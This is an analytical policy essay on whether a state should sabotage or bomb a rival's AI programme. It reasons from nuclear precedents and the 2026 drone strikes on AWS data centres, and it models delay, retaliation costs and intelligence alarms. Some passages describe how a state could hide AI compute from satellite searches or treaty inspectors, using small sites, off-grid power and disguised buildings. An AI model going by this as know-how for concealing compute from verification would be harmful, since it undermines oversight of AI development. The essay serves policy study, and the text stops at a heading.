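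Inspectors know considerably less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before the bombing. The IAEA had verified about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. It believes about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has not been able to check since. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

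Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, according to the text of Grossi's November report, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo that September but renounced them in November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the latest quarter. The IAEA can no longer rule out that Iran has diverted material to a weapon. This reflects the limits of what inspectors know and is not evidence that Iran has diverted any.

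The loss also weakens the estimate of nine months to a year. Analysts can count the destroyed plants, but the true delay would be shorter if a plant they can't find is still working. An attack can therefore increase both the average delay and the uncertainty around it, which a state afraid of surprise may not think worthwhile.

It is still unclear whether the attacks have made Iran more determined. Just Security expected them to make a nuclear-armed Iran more likely in the long run. By September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) was reporting alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. Iran still denies that it wants a bomb. Historians needed the Iraqi regime's own records to learn how it had responded to the attack on Osirak, and nobody outside Iran has the equivalent Iranian records yet.

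### When states attack, and how well it works

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps tested which conditions made attacks on nuclear programmes more likely. They tried to avoid picking cases to suit an argument by collecting the known attacks since 1941 and cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back. Earlier violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. An estimate nearly three standard errors from zero would rarely arise by chance. Other researchers later got the same numbers from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but doesn't test whether the result would hold for a different choice of cases.

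Fear of reprisals deterred attacks less than one might expect. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states will accept serious consequences to attack a programme they think gravely threatens them. But Fuhrmann's own history records that Indian officials held back from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because they feared condemnation, and that George W. Bush refused to order a US strike on al-Kibar because he expected a severe backlash. Attacks are so rare that such fears could have prevented several without leaving a clear pattern in the data.

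Their second study covered 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were, as happened to the United States in Iraq in 1991. The successful attacks mostly came well before the target was close to having a nuclear weapon, when attacks are hardest to justify.

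In early 2012, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) applied these findings to Iran. It argued that an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had no history of direct war, and that an attack would probably fail, because Iran had dispersed its sites and could rebuild without foreign help. Israel and Iran exchanged direct strikes in 2024, so the main reason for thinking an attack unlikely no longer held when the attack came the following year. The forecast that an attack would probably fail also looks reasonable, if six months is about right.

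A count of attacks doesn't measure any effect on other countries. The Hill's *Trump’s bombs won’t solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes the strategist Matthew Kroenig, who argued after June 2025 that leaders everywhere must now consider the risk of American bombing if they start an illegal nuclear programme. The article disputes this, and a nervous government could also conclude that it needs a bomb quickly and in secret. As with Miller's point about sanctions, the successes would be programmes that never start. This deterrent effect matters less for AI, because the state that Washington worries about already has a large programme and there are few others to deter.

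### From reactors to data centres

The Iranian strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in March 2026 come closest to testing how much time an attack buys. Amazon divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that an ordinary accident should disable only one. According to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, drones directly hit two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported AWS's initial estimate that restoring power and connections would take "at least a day".

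Restoring service took far longer than that. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and the whole region became unavailable. In mid-September AWS said that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the Emirati zones, and that it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that some customers lost data permanently.

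Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in Bahrain had moved their work to other regions before the April failure. The strikes put a site out of service for more than six months, but the outage was much shorter for customers who had copies and somewhere else to run them. If an AI developer's data centre burned down, the length of the delay would similarly depend on whether the developer had both.

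The case for expecting a long delay begins with how exposed data centres are. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that large data centres are hard to hide, and that their guards and fences are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. The biggest training runs need tens of thousands of chips working closely together, so spreading them across sites would make training harder. Amazon's customers could move to spare machines in other regions, but Chinese developers are short of chips, and export controls would slow their replacements. If one country leads the other by only months, a delay of months could also decide which reaches a given capability first.

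On the other hand, Iran's enriched uranium seems to have outlasted the plants that made it. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are far easier to save because their owner can copy them. The lost AWS data shows that a copy helps only if someone made it before the attack, but a developer that feared an attack would surely make several. Most of the staff would also survive and keep what they had learned. The rival could also take over computers from commercial users or rent them abroad, and an attacker could prevent the renting only by bombing third countries.

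Rivals can also prepare for attack. Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data centre project and is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings. The first strike on a Chinese or American data centre would give every other developer a reason to take similar precautions, so a second strike would probably achieve less.

### Putting the delay into the example

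The last section estimated the delay from export controls, which reduce everything the rival buys from then on. Bombing destroys only what the rival already has. Suppose the rival needs an amount of compute *N*, is about to reach it, and loses an amount *D* in an attack. If it goes on acquiring chips at the rate it had planned, and its stock was doubling every *g* months, then:

delay = *g* × log₂(1 + *D* / *N*)

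If *g* is again nine months, even losing every chip would delay the rival by only nine months, because it would acquire the same number in that time. The delay is shorter if training also gets cheaper at the rate assumed earlier.

| Share of the needed compute destroyed | Delay if only chips improve | Delay if training also gets cheaper | *e* over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2.9 months | 1.5 months | 0.06 to 0.12 |
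| Half | 5.3 months | 3.1 months | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| All | 9.0 months | 6.0 months | 0.25 to 0.38 |

These figures leave out the time needed to build new halls and connect them to power, which the AWS case suggests could add many months. They also leave out whatever the rival could requisition or rent. An attack that also stopped the supply of new chips would cause a longer delay, but it would require a much larger campaign and carry a higher risk of war.

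The worked example gave attack an *e* of 0.70, which corresponds to nearly 17 months. American intelligence's estimate of six months for Iran would make it 0.25. At that value and a cost of 40, an attack is better than preparing only when *p* is above 0.80, even if the rival's success would cost 200. If the rival's success would cost 100, preparing is better at any *p*. The Pentagon's estimate of one to two years would put *e* between 0.50 and 1, so the dispute over Iran alone could reverse the recommendation.

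Interdiction does no better on certainty. Read with the Obama administration's estimate, Stuxnet implies an *e* of at least 0.75, and read with Barzashka's it implies roughly zero or less. The invented 0.40 lies between them, but nothing in the record supports that figure over its neighbours. (Supporters of MAIM believe that sabotaging an AI programme would be easy enough for the threat alone to deter.)

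### What the attacker pays

The cost of 40 stood for a 2 per cent chance of a war costing 2,000. The nuclear cases give some idea of how widely retaliation by weaker states can vary. Iraq and Syria did not strike back at once, but Iran did. In 2026 it fired on Israel and on Gulf states that host American bases, and choked off the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Six months into that war, Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) reported that American military stocks were drained, political support was falling and the nuclear programme was still unresolved.

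No state has bombed a nuclear power's weapons programme to stop it advancing, though some governments have come close. President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964, and the Soviet Union contemplated it in 1969, when China already had the bomb. Both held back, and the nuclear war they feared from a Chinese arsenal has not happened. This is a reminder that leaders have overestimated the danger of a rival's success before, though it doesn't prove that either government was right about the odds.

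An attack on data centres also risks retaliation against the attacker's own. The United States has far more AI compute than China, so an exchange that destroyed the same number of sites on each side might increase its percentage lead but cause it much larger financial losses. Its companies also run data centres in many countries within reach of missiles or saboteurs. A Chinese planner would weigh the same exchange differently, since China has less to lose and is behind.

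Attacks would also harm civilians. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, while Iranian officials counted more than a thousand dead after the twelve days of June 2025. Data centres have small staffs, but banks, hospitals and public offices may depend on the same building as an AI developer. Reuters reports that the AWS outages disrupted some banking in the Gulf.

An attacker starts with a weak legal case. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend that right to pre-emptive attacks, but few extend it to preventive ones. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid. According to Tabnak's text, Grossi holds that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the Charter.

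An attack on an AI programme would in one respect be even harder to justify. Iraq and Iran had both promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so an attacker could at least accuse them of breaking that promise. Neither China nor the United States has promised not to build AGI. Data centres lack the special protection that a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations, but they are still civilian objects unless they make an effective contribution to military action. Sabotage that causes physical damage raises legal problems too. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats Stuxnet as a use of force, though its experts disagreed about whether it amounted to an armed attack. The muted response to al-Kibar suggests that attackers sometimes face little punishment for breaking the law, but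 Syria had few friends and China is a permanent member of the Security Council.

Finally, the attacker would lose information. No inspectors visit AI laboratories, but outsiders learn a lot from the papers and open models that Chinese developers publish. Beijing would have good reason to stop their publication after an attack, just as Iran shut out the IAEA.

### A more determined rival

So far, *e* has counted only the delay. If the attack also makes the rival try harder, the probability of success rises from *p* to some higher value *p′*, and the share of the danger that the attack really removes becomes:

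effective *e* = 1 − (1 − *e*) × *p′* / *p*

The six-month delay has an *e* of 0.25. If *p* was 0.40, and anger or fear leads the rival's government to put more money and its best people into the programme so that *p′* is 0.50, the effective *e* falls to 0.06. At a *p′* of 0.53 it reaches zero, and the attacker has lost 40 without reducing the danger. Above that, the attack increases the danger. For an attack with the original *e* of 0.70, *p′* would have to be more than three times *p* to cancel the benefit.

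The damage to the rival's data centres is immediate, while a bigger budget or a new state project takes time to produce results. An assessment that covers only two years therefore counts most of the delay but may miss most of the reaction. In 1983, two years after the Osirak raid, the attack would have looked like a success because Iraq had lost its reactor and barely begun its secret programme, but by 1991 Iraq was close to a bomb.

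## How well can a state see a rival's AI programme?

Every calculation so far has started from *p*, the rival's chance of success if nobody stops it. A government has to estimate *p* from what it can observe, and some parts of an AI programme are much easier to observe than others.

| Part of the programme | What outsiders can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location, building progress, rough power capacity | Who uses the computers, and for what |
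| Chips | Legal sales fairly well; smuggling and renting within wide margins | Where many of the chips are |
| Released models | What they can do, by testing them | Whether the developer has a better one |
| Unreleased models | Leaks, boasts and spies' reports | Most of what they can do, and how the developer uses them |
| Algorithms | Whatever researchers publish | Recent improvements |
| Intentions | Speeches, plans and budgets | Whether leaders mean what they say |

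The easier rows mostly cover the rival's resources. A government that knows those resources well can estimate the most the rival could do this year, but it may still have little idea what the rival is trying to do.

### What satellite images show

A large AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers look for this equipment in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can shed, then use that to estimate how much power its computers draw and how many chips that power could run. A power estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so if the estimate is 100 megawatts (MW), the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

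Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the sites are American, and American developers have to file building and air-quality permits, which are often publicly available online. Coverage of China is probably worse. But intelligence agencies have better satellites than a research group can hire, and they can also intercept communications.

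Satellite images are most useful while a site is being built. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checked this against images of the site and found that the steelwork was apparently only nearing completion in August. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so a watching state should get plenty of notice that a rival is adding capacity. Images reveal much less once the roof is on. Cars in the car park show that staff are at work, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

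### Looking for hidden sites

A rival that wanted to hide a project could build smaller or disguise the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can be before searchers lose it. It cites a test of a classifier, a program that sorts satellite images into data centres and other buildings. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the unit used earlier to count China's chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a small building. A site a tenth of that size has equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A group of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container.

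A program that searches for large hidden data centres should be judged by how often it flags other buildings, as well as by how many of the sites it finds. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings, ten of which are hidden data centres. A program that flags all ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces about 1,010 suspects. Someone then has to check all of them to rule out the 1,000 false alarms, and the country may not let inspectors in.

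The classifier's sample also provides little evidence about sites whose owners are trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to hide. They get a rough upper limit from sales records. Researchers can trace most of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide to an owner, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for.

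Searchers can also look for unusual demand on the power grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and some aircraft carriers have reactors that could generate that much, so a determined state might power a secret site without using the grid. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, concluded that the seabed is an unlikely hiding place compared with underground or disguised sites, though the risk isn't zero.

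A hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would hold less than 4 per cent of China's compute, by ChinaTalk's estimate. If a decisive capability needs the biggest training run anyone has attempted, a state can probably tolerate missing such a site. But if the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, as in the earlier estimate, and the work chips do per watt grows 1.6-fold each year, a project that needs 130 MW today would need only 10 MW in about twenty months. Outsiders are therefore more likely to detect the first system of a given kind being built than a later copy.

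### Checking a limit on compute

If the two states agreed to limit AI training, inspectors could use more than satellites to check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' job into three parts: keeping declared data centres within the rules, making sure that new chips go only to those data centres, and finding undeclared chips. They think the first two are technically feasible today. Inspectors could watch declared sites continuously and switch them off as a last resort. New chips are fairly easy to follow because a few companies dominate the supply chain, and only one firm, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. The search for undeclared chips fails first, for the reasons just given.

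This is a judgement about technology, and it has no error rate. It doesn't address whether governments would agree to any of it. Tracking new chips, for example, would mean letting inspectors into Chinese factories.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests several overlapping checks. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. They could also ask suppliers of specialised equipment where it went, and question implausible explanations, such as a big AI company's claim to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations. Inspectors would still struggle to find a well-hidden site with good security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adding spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff, and suggests that these could be ready within a year. They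 are also among the few methods that could reveal what a project is for.

### The arms-control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the difficulty is more fundamental than finding buildings. In their essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, they argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because it has two properties at once.

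Military and civilian AI look alike, so an inspector has to examine a system closely to tell which it is. But AI is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Each state would therefore rather compete than admit the other's inspectors, even if both would gain from a limit they could check.

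Nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses, but they are limited to a few areas. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks or car industry, which helps explain why governments have tolerated the IAEA. Warships avoid the problem in another way, because they are easy to tell apart from civilian ships. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" to inspect large general-purpose models.

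Their argument is strongest against rules about how a state uses AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply to civilian and military work alike, so nobody would need to tell the two apart. Inspectors would have to count chips and check how heavily the chips were being used, and researchers are working on ways to do this without reading the developer's code or data. If those methods work, compute may lie partly outside the dead zone. But the methods are unproven, and a government that suspects inspectors of spying may not trust cryptography to protect its secrets.

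Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to keep military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. This might help with drones, but it would help less with a rival's AGI, which could do military work on any hardware. Vaynman and Volpe are less worried about surprise than Stokes is, because they expect companies to keep leading the field and announcing their breakthroughs. That would no longer hold if a government took over the leading project and classified it, which is when a rival would most need to know about breakthroughs.

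### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a government has some warning system, made up of satellites, spies and tests of released models, that either raises an alarm or doesn't. It has a hit rate *h*, the chance of an alarm if the rival is on course to succeed, and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance of one if it isn't. After an alarm, the probability of success is:

*p*(success | alarm) = *h* × *p* / (*h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

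This is the same calculation as for the enrichment plant earlier. With a prior *p* (the estimate before any alarm) of 10 per cent, a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 100 such situations would produce eight correct alarms and nine false ones, so an alarm would raise the estimate to 8 in 17, or 47 per cent. With the same prior but 60 per cent hits and 30 per cent false alarms, an alarm would raise the estimate only to 18 per cent.

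The next table applies these figures to the worked example, with a loss of 200 if the rival succeeds. As before, the best single response is negotiation from 2 to 20 per cent, export controls from 20 to 25, interdiction from 25 to about 53, and attack above that.

| Information | Estimate after alarm | Estimate without alarm | Choice after alarm | Choice without alarm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
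| None | – | 10% | – | Negotiate | 16 |
| Poor alarm (60% hits, 30% false) | 18% | 6% | Negotiate | Negotiate | 16 |
| Good alarm (80% hits, 10% false) | 47% | 2.4% | Interdict | Negotiate | 14.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | Attack | Prepare only | 10 |

The good alarm is worth 1.2, the difference between 16 and 14.8. In eight cases out of 100 the alarm is right, and the state saves 23 each time by switching from negotiation to interdiction. In another nine the alarm is wrong, and switching leaves the state 7 worse off each time. The net saving is 121 over 100 cases, or about 1.2 per case.

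The poor alarm doesn't help the state, because the state negotiates whether or not it hears the alarm. An intelligence chief could truthfully tell the president that the danger had almost doubled without giving the president a reason to change policy.

That result depends on the list of options. If the government were also deciding whether to pay to protect its power grid, and a 15 per cent estimate was enough to justify it, the poor alarm would be useful. A second poor alarm could also help, because if the two make mistakes independently and both go off, the estimate rises to 31 per cent, which is enough for interdiction. Several weak indicators can therefore be worth collecting together even when each is of little use alone.

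Removing an option can make information less valuable. Perfect information is worth 6 in the table partly because the state attacks when it learns that the rival will succeed. If the state has ruled out an attack, or if an attack would delay the rival as little as the last section suggested, it interdicts instead and the information is worth 3.2.

People who start with different estimates can also reasonably disagree about what to do after the same alarm. After the good alarm, an official who started at 1 per cent would move to 7.5 per cent and should negotiate, while a colleague who started at 30 per cent would move to 77 per cent and, by the example's figures, should attack.

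### Two mistakes about Iraq

Nobody knows how often intelligence agencies would detect a rival's AI programme, or how often they would report one that doesn't exist. The record on nuclear weapons isn't reassuring. Western agencies missed a nuclear weapons programme in Iraq before 1991, and in 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had one.

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and reported nothing wrong. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found that more than twenty sites had been part of the weapons programme. Analysts missed them partly because Iraq was enriching uranium with huge electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient. They had been looking for methods they considered sensible. An AI developer that found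 an unfashionable route to AGI might escape notice in the same way.

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies jointly stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and expanding some of them. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, and experts at the Energy Department doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for centrifuges. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and a presidential commission later found that the agencies had been badly wrong.

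The first mistake contributed to the second, because analysts who had been fooled by one hidden programme were readier to believe in another, and they took a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had got better at hiding things. An agency can miss fewer programmes by demanding less evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. The error it should prefer depends on the losses in the example, but an agency that has just been publicly embarrassed is unlikely to choose on that basis.

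The analysts also misjudged how an innocent Iraq would behave, which could have made their conclusions badly wrong even if everything they observed was correct. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, which made sense if it was hiding weapons. Suppose a guilty Iraq had a 90 per cent chance of obstructing them and an innocent one only 10 per cent. Obstruction would then raise the estimated probability that Iraq had weapons from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. But the investigators later reported that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. If that gave even an innocent Iraq an 80 per cent chance of obstructing, the estimate should have risen only to 53 per cent.

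Many of the reports also shared a source. Most of the evidence for mobile biological-weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and his claims reached Washington in about a hundred separate reports. Because these all repeated one man's account, they did not corroborate one another as independent reports would have. The same thing could happen with AI if a single rumour about a secret Chinese project reached Washington through a newspaper, an allied spy service and a company executive.

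### Hiding, bluffing and misreading

A rival can change both rates on purpose. Concealing its programme lowers the hit rate, while bluffing raises the false-alarm rate and may also make other states doubt real alarms. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make both easier by filling the world with disinformation and noise, and argues that human sources will therefore become more important.

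Secrecy is also weak evidence that a state is trying to build AGI. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, lists concealment among the ways for a state to protect its AI programme from attack, along with hardening its buildings and making them more resilient. China could reasonably move data centres underground because Americans talk about bombing them, whether or not it was trying to build AGI. If Washington then took the digging as proof of an AGI project, it would be alarmed by a precaution that American threats had prompted.

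Many AI bluffs will probably come from companies. Mueller points out that AI firms have strong reasons to exaggerate what AGI will do, since this attracts investment, and that the American government has a fairly small voice by comparison. Chinese officials will overestimate the danger if they take every claim from Silicon Valley literally, but if they discount them all, they may be unprepared when one turns out to be true.

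Analysts also go wrong by mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as they do. Leading American companies say openly that they want to build AGI, so an American analyst who sees a huge Chinese data centre may assume that it has the same purpose. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, compared the two countries' technical progress, national ambition and infrastructure, and judged that the United States led in model performance but that China was better organised to pursue AGI (SCSP, 2025). Experts at a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) could see much the same data centres and official plans, but they warned against treating the competition as a symmetrical race, because China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries under its "AI Plus" strategy.

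Chinese analysts can make the same error about the United States. Because the party can direct any company in China, they might assume that Washington has similar control over OpenAI or Anthropic, and mistake a product launch for a move by the American government. Outside analysts who consider other explanations for a piece of evidence, and estimate how likely each one is, at least give colleagues a specific judgement to challenge.

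### No agreed sign that AGI has arrived

An alarm's hit rate can be measured only if people can agree afterwards whether the event happened. After the Gulf War, inspectors could visit Iraq's enrichment plants and establish what had been built. No such test exists for AGI. Third Way's *what is the artificial intelligence singularity* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, already qualified. Other experts think AGI is decades away. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. An accountant could check that threshold, but it has no obvious connection with the balance of power.

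RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a war game in which participants playing senior American officials first receive intelligence that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. Then an American company reports crossing a performance threshold that it says is AGI, and asks for government support. The intelligence is about what China intends to do, and the company stands to gain from its claim. The officials would have to respond to both reports without an agreed test of whether either country was close to AGI.

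Experts at the Federation of American Scientists discussion suggested watching for particular capabilities instead of using the word. They named systems that can automate a large part of research and development, work alone for long periods, or make a real difference to military outcomes. These capabilities come in degrees, so a state would still have to choose the level at which it would act. But officials could test a system against that level, and two governments could argue about the result without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

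Other proposals from 2026 would gather different information. Stokes wants to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, as described earlier. His CNAS colleague Daniel Remler concentrates on models that China has already released. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) criticises the US Commerce Department for having published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late. Remler wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release, a classified testing programme, monthly meetings with allies and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. He also wants the assessments to cover what a model can do, as well as how far it trails American ones, which is useful here because a model can become dangerous to rival states while it is still less capable than theirs.

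Testing released models would be least likely to raise an alarm in the case that matters most, because a developer that had built something decisive would have good reason not to release it. Testing can still reveal a trend, and it would be informative if a leading Chinese company suddenly stopped releasing models, though bankruptcy or a new regulation could also explain that.

The Institute for Progress wants American companies to publish how far they have automated their own AI research, and wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Automated research may be the most useful indicator, because a programme that had automated most of its work could start to move much faster, but it is also among the hardest to observe from outside. The American disclosures would show analysts what a programme looks like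 at each stage, which would give them some basis for hit rates that they now have to invent. The disclosures wouldn't reveal China's progress directly, and the comparison would be less useful if Chinese developers worked differently. Beijing could also read them, which would help it judge the American programme.

### Is the ambiguous period the most dangerous one?

In the essay that opens the debate in Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she thinks uncertainty about AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states know that something important may be coming but can't tell what their rivals have, what they intend or what would provoke them. They assume the worst, arm in response and alarm each other further. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin,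 Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse in one respect, because satellites can't count improvements to an algorithm the way they count missiles.

Kreps concludes that moving faster towards AGI might be safer because it would shorten the ambiguous period. She assumes that governments and companies can see enough of each other's progress to adjust, through signs such as published test results and the size of training runs. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how a crisis will unfold and so avoid misreading each other.

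Much of Kreps's conclusion rests on that assumption about transparency. If both sides speed up and also become more secretive, the period of ambiguity may be shorter, but each side will find it harder to judge the other's progress in any given month. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, adds that speed is also dangerous because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. The two also disagree about dates. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which leaves a long period of ambiguity to shorten. Brundage expects computers to outperform people at almost every economically valuable task done on a computer by the end of 2027, so there would be little to gain by hurrying.

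Better information can also start a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis began in 1962 when American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites that the US government hadn't known about. In the worked example, the state negotiates and never attacks if it has no information, but with perfect information it attacks in the one case in ten where the rival would succeed. Perfect information lowers the state's expected loss, but the rival may prefer to keep its programme hard to observe, and a state that wants inspections will have to offer some assurance about what it would do if inspectors found something.

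## When progress is fast, should a state act early or wait?

The last section assumed that the state had the warning system's result before it had to choose. Real intelligence takes time to collect, and the rival keeps working in the meantime. Suppose the good alarm, with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, needs six months of collection before the state can rely on it. The state can act now on what it already knows, or wait and choose with better information.

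Firms face a similar choice. A company that builds a factory can't get its money back if demand then collapses. If it waits a year to see what happens to demand, it gives up a year's profit but keeps the freedom not to build. Economists call that freedom a real option, and it can be worth more than investing now, even when the investment looks profitable. Bombing a rival's data centres is among the least reversible decisions a government can make, so the same reasoning favours waiting before an attack.

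Waiting becomes less valuable if the rival may finish its programme first, or if a measure that works now may stop working, for instance because the rival moves its computers underground or learns to make its own chips.

### What six months of waiting costs

Take the state from the last section, which puts the rival's chance of success within two years at 10 per cent and the loss at 200. On what it knows now, its best single response is to negotiate, with an expected loss of 16. Suppose it does nothing for six months instead, and then follows the alarm. The result depends on *q*, the chance that a dangerous programme (one that would succeed within the two years) finishes in the first six months:

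expected loss from waiting = 14.8 + 6.7 × *q*

The 14.8 is the loss from the last section, where the alarm was ready at once. If a dangerous programme finishes before the alarm is ready, the state loses the full 200. If the programme is still running by then, the state can respond, and it loses about 133 on average. Multiplying the difference of 67 by the one-in-ten chance that a programme is dangerous gives the 6.7. Waiting therefore beats negotiating now only if *q* is below about 18 per cent.

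If a dangerous programme is equally likely to finish in any month of the two years, *q* is 25 per cent and waiting is slightly worse than acting early, at 16.5 against 16 (lower is better). If analysts think the rival still has several slow steps ahead, *q* might be 5 per cent, and waiting is better, at 15.1. The overall chance of success is 10 per cent in both cases, so the state can't use that figure alone to decide whether to wait.

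If the rival also becomes harder to sabotage, so that interdiction after six months removes 30 per cent of the danger instead of 40 per cent, export controls become the better response to an alarm. The limit on *q* then falls from 18 per cent to about 8 per cent. Even this lower limit overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes that the other measures work as well when they start six months late.

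### Acting while waiting

The state doesn't have to sit idle for six months. It could open talks now and switch to interdiction only if the alarm goes off. Suppose that switching ends the talks and cancels anything they would have achieved, and that *q* is 25 per cent:

| What the state does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Attack now | 46 |
| Interdict now | 20 |
| Do nothing for six months, then follow the alarm | 16.5 |
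| Negotiate and ignore the alarm | 16 |
| Negotiate now, interdict if the alarm goes off | 15.4 |

As long as the alarm itself costs nothing, the last plan can't do worse than only negotiating, however fast the rival moves, because the state can always ignore the alarm.

Negotiating first can still be better than attacking immediately when the danger is much greater. In the worked example, if the rival has a 60 per cent chance of success and its success would mean a loss of 200, the best single response is an immediate attack, with an expected loss of 76. Negotiating for six months and attacking only after an alarm reduces the expected loss to 74.6, even though a quarter of the dangerous programmes finish during the talks. The expected loss is lower because in most of the cases where the rival would have failed anyway, there is no alarm and the state avoids the risk of war.

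That margin is small. If the rival used the six months to disperse its computers, so that an attack removed 60 per cent of the danger instead of 70, the loss from talking first would rise to 81.8 and attacking at once would be better. An advocate of early force therefore has to show both that the danger is serious and that force will work noticeably less well later. The nuclear record offers some support for the second claim, since the successful attacks mostly came early and Iran moved some of its work into mountains. But attackers also know least about a programme in its early stages.

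Talks do little to protect a state while it waits if they achieve as little as those between the United States and China have so far. Other steps can also start early. Frelinger and Mueller intend their resilience programme to keep as many long-term options open as possible, and a stronger power grid is useful whether or not warning signs appear. Export controls are another early option, but their effects are harder to undo.

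### Watching a programme that may be close

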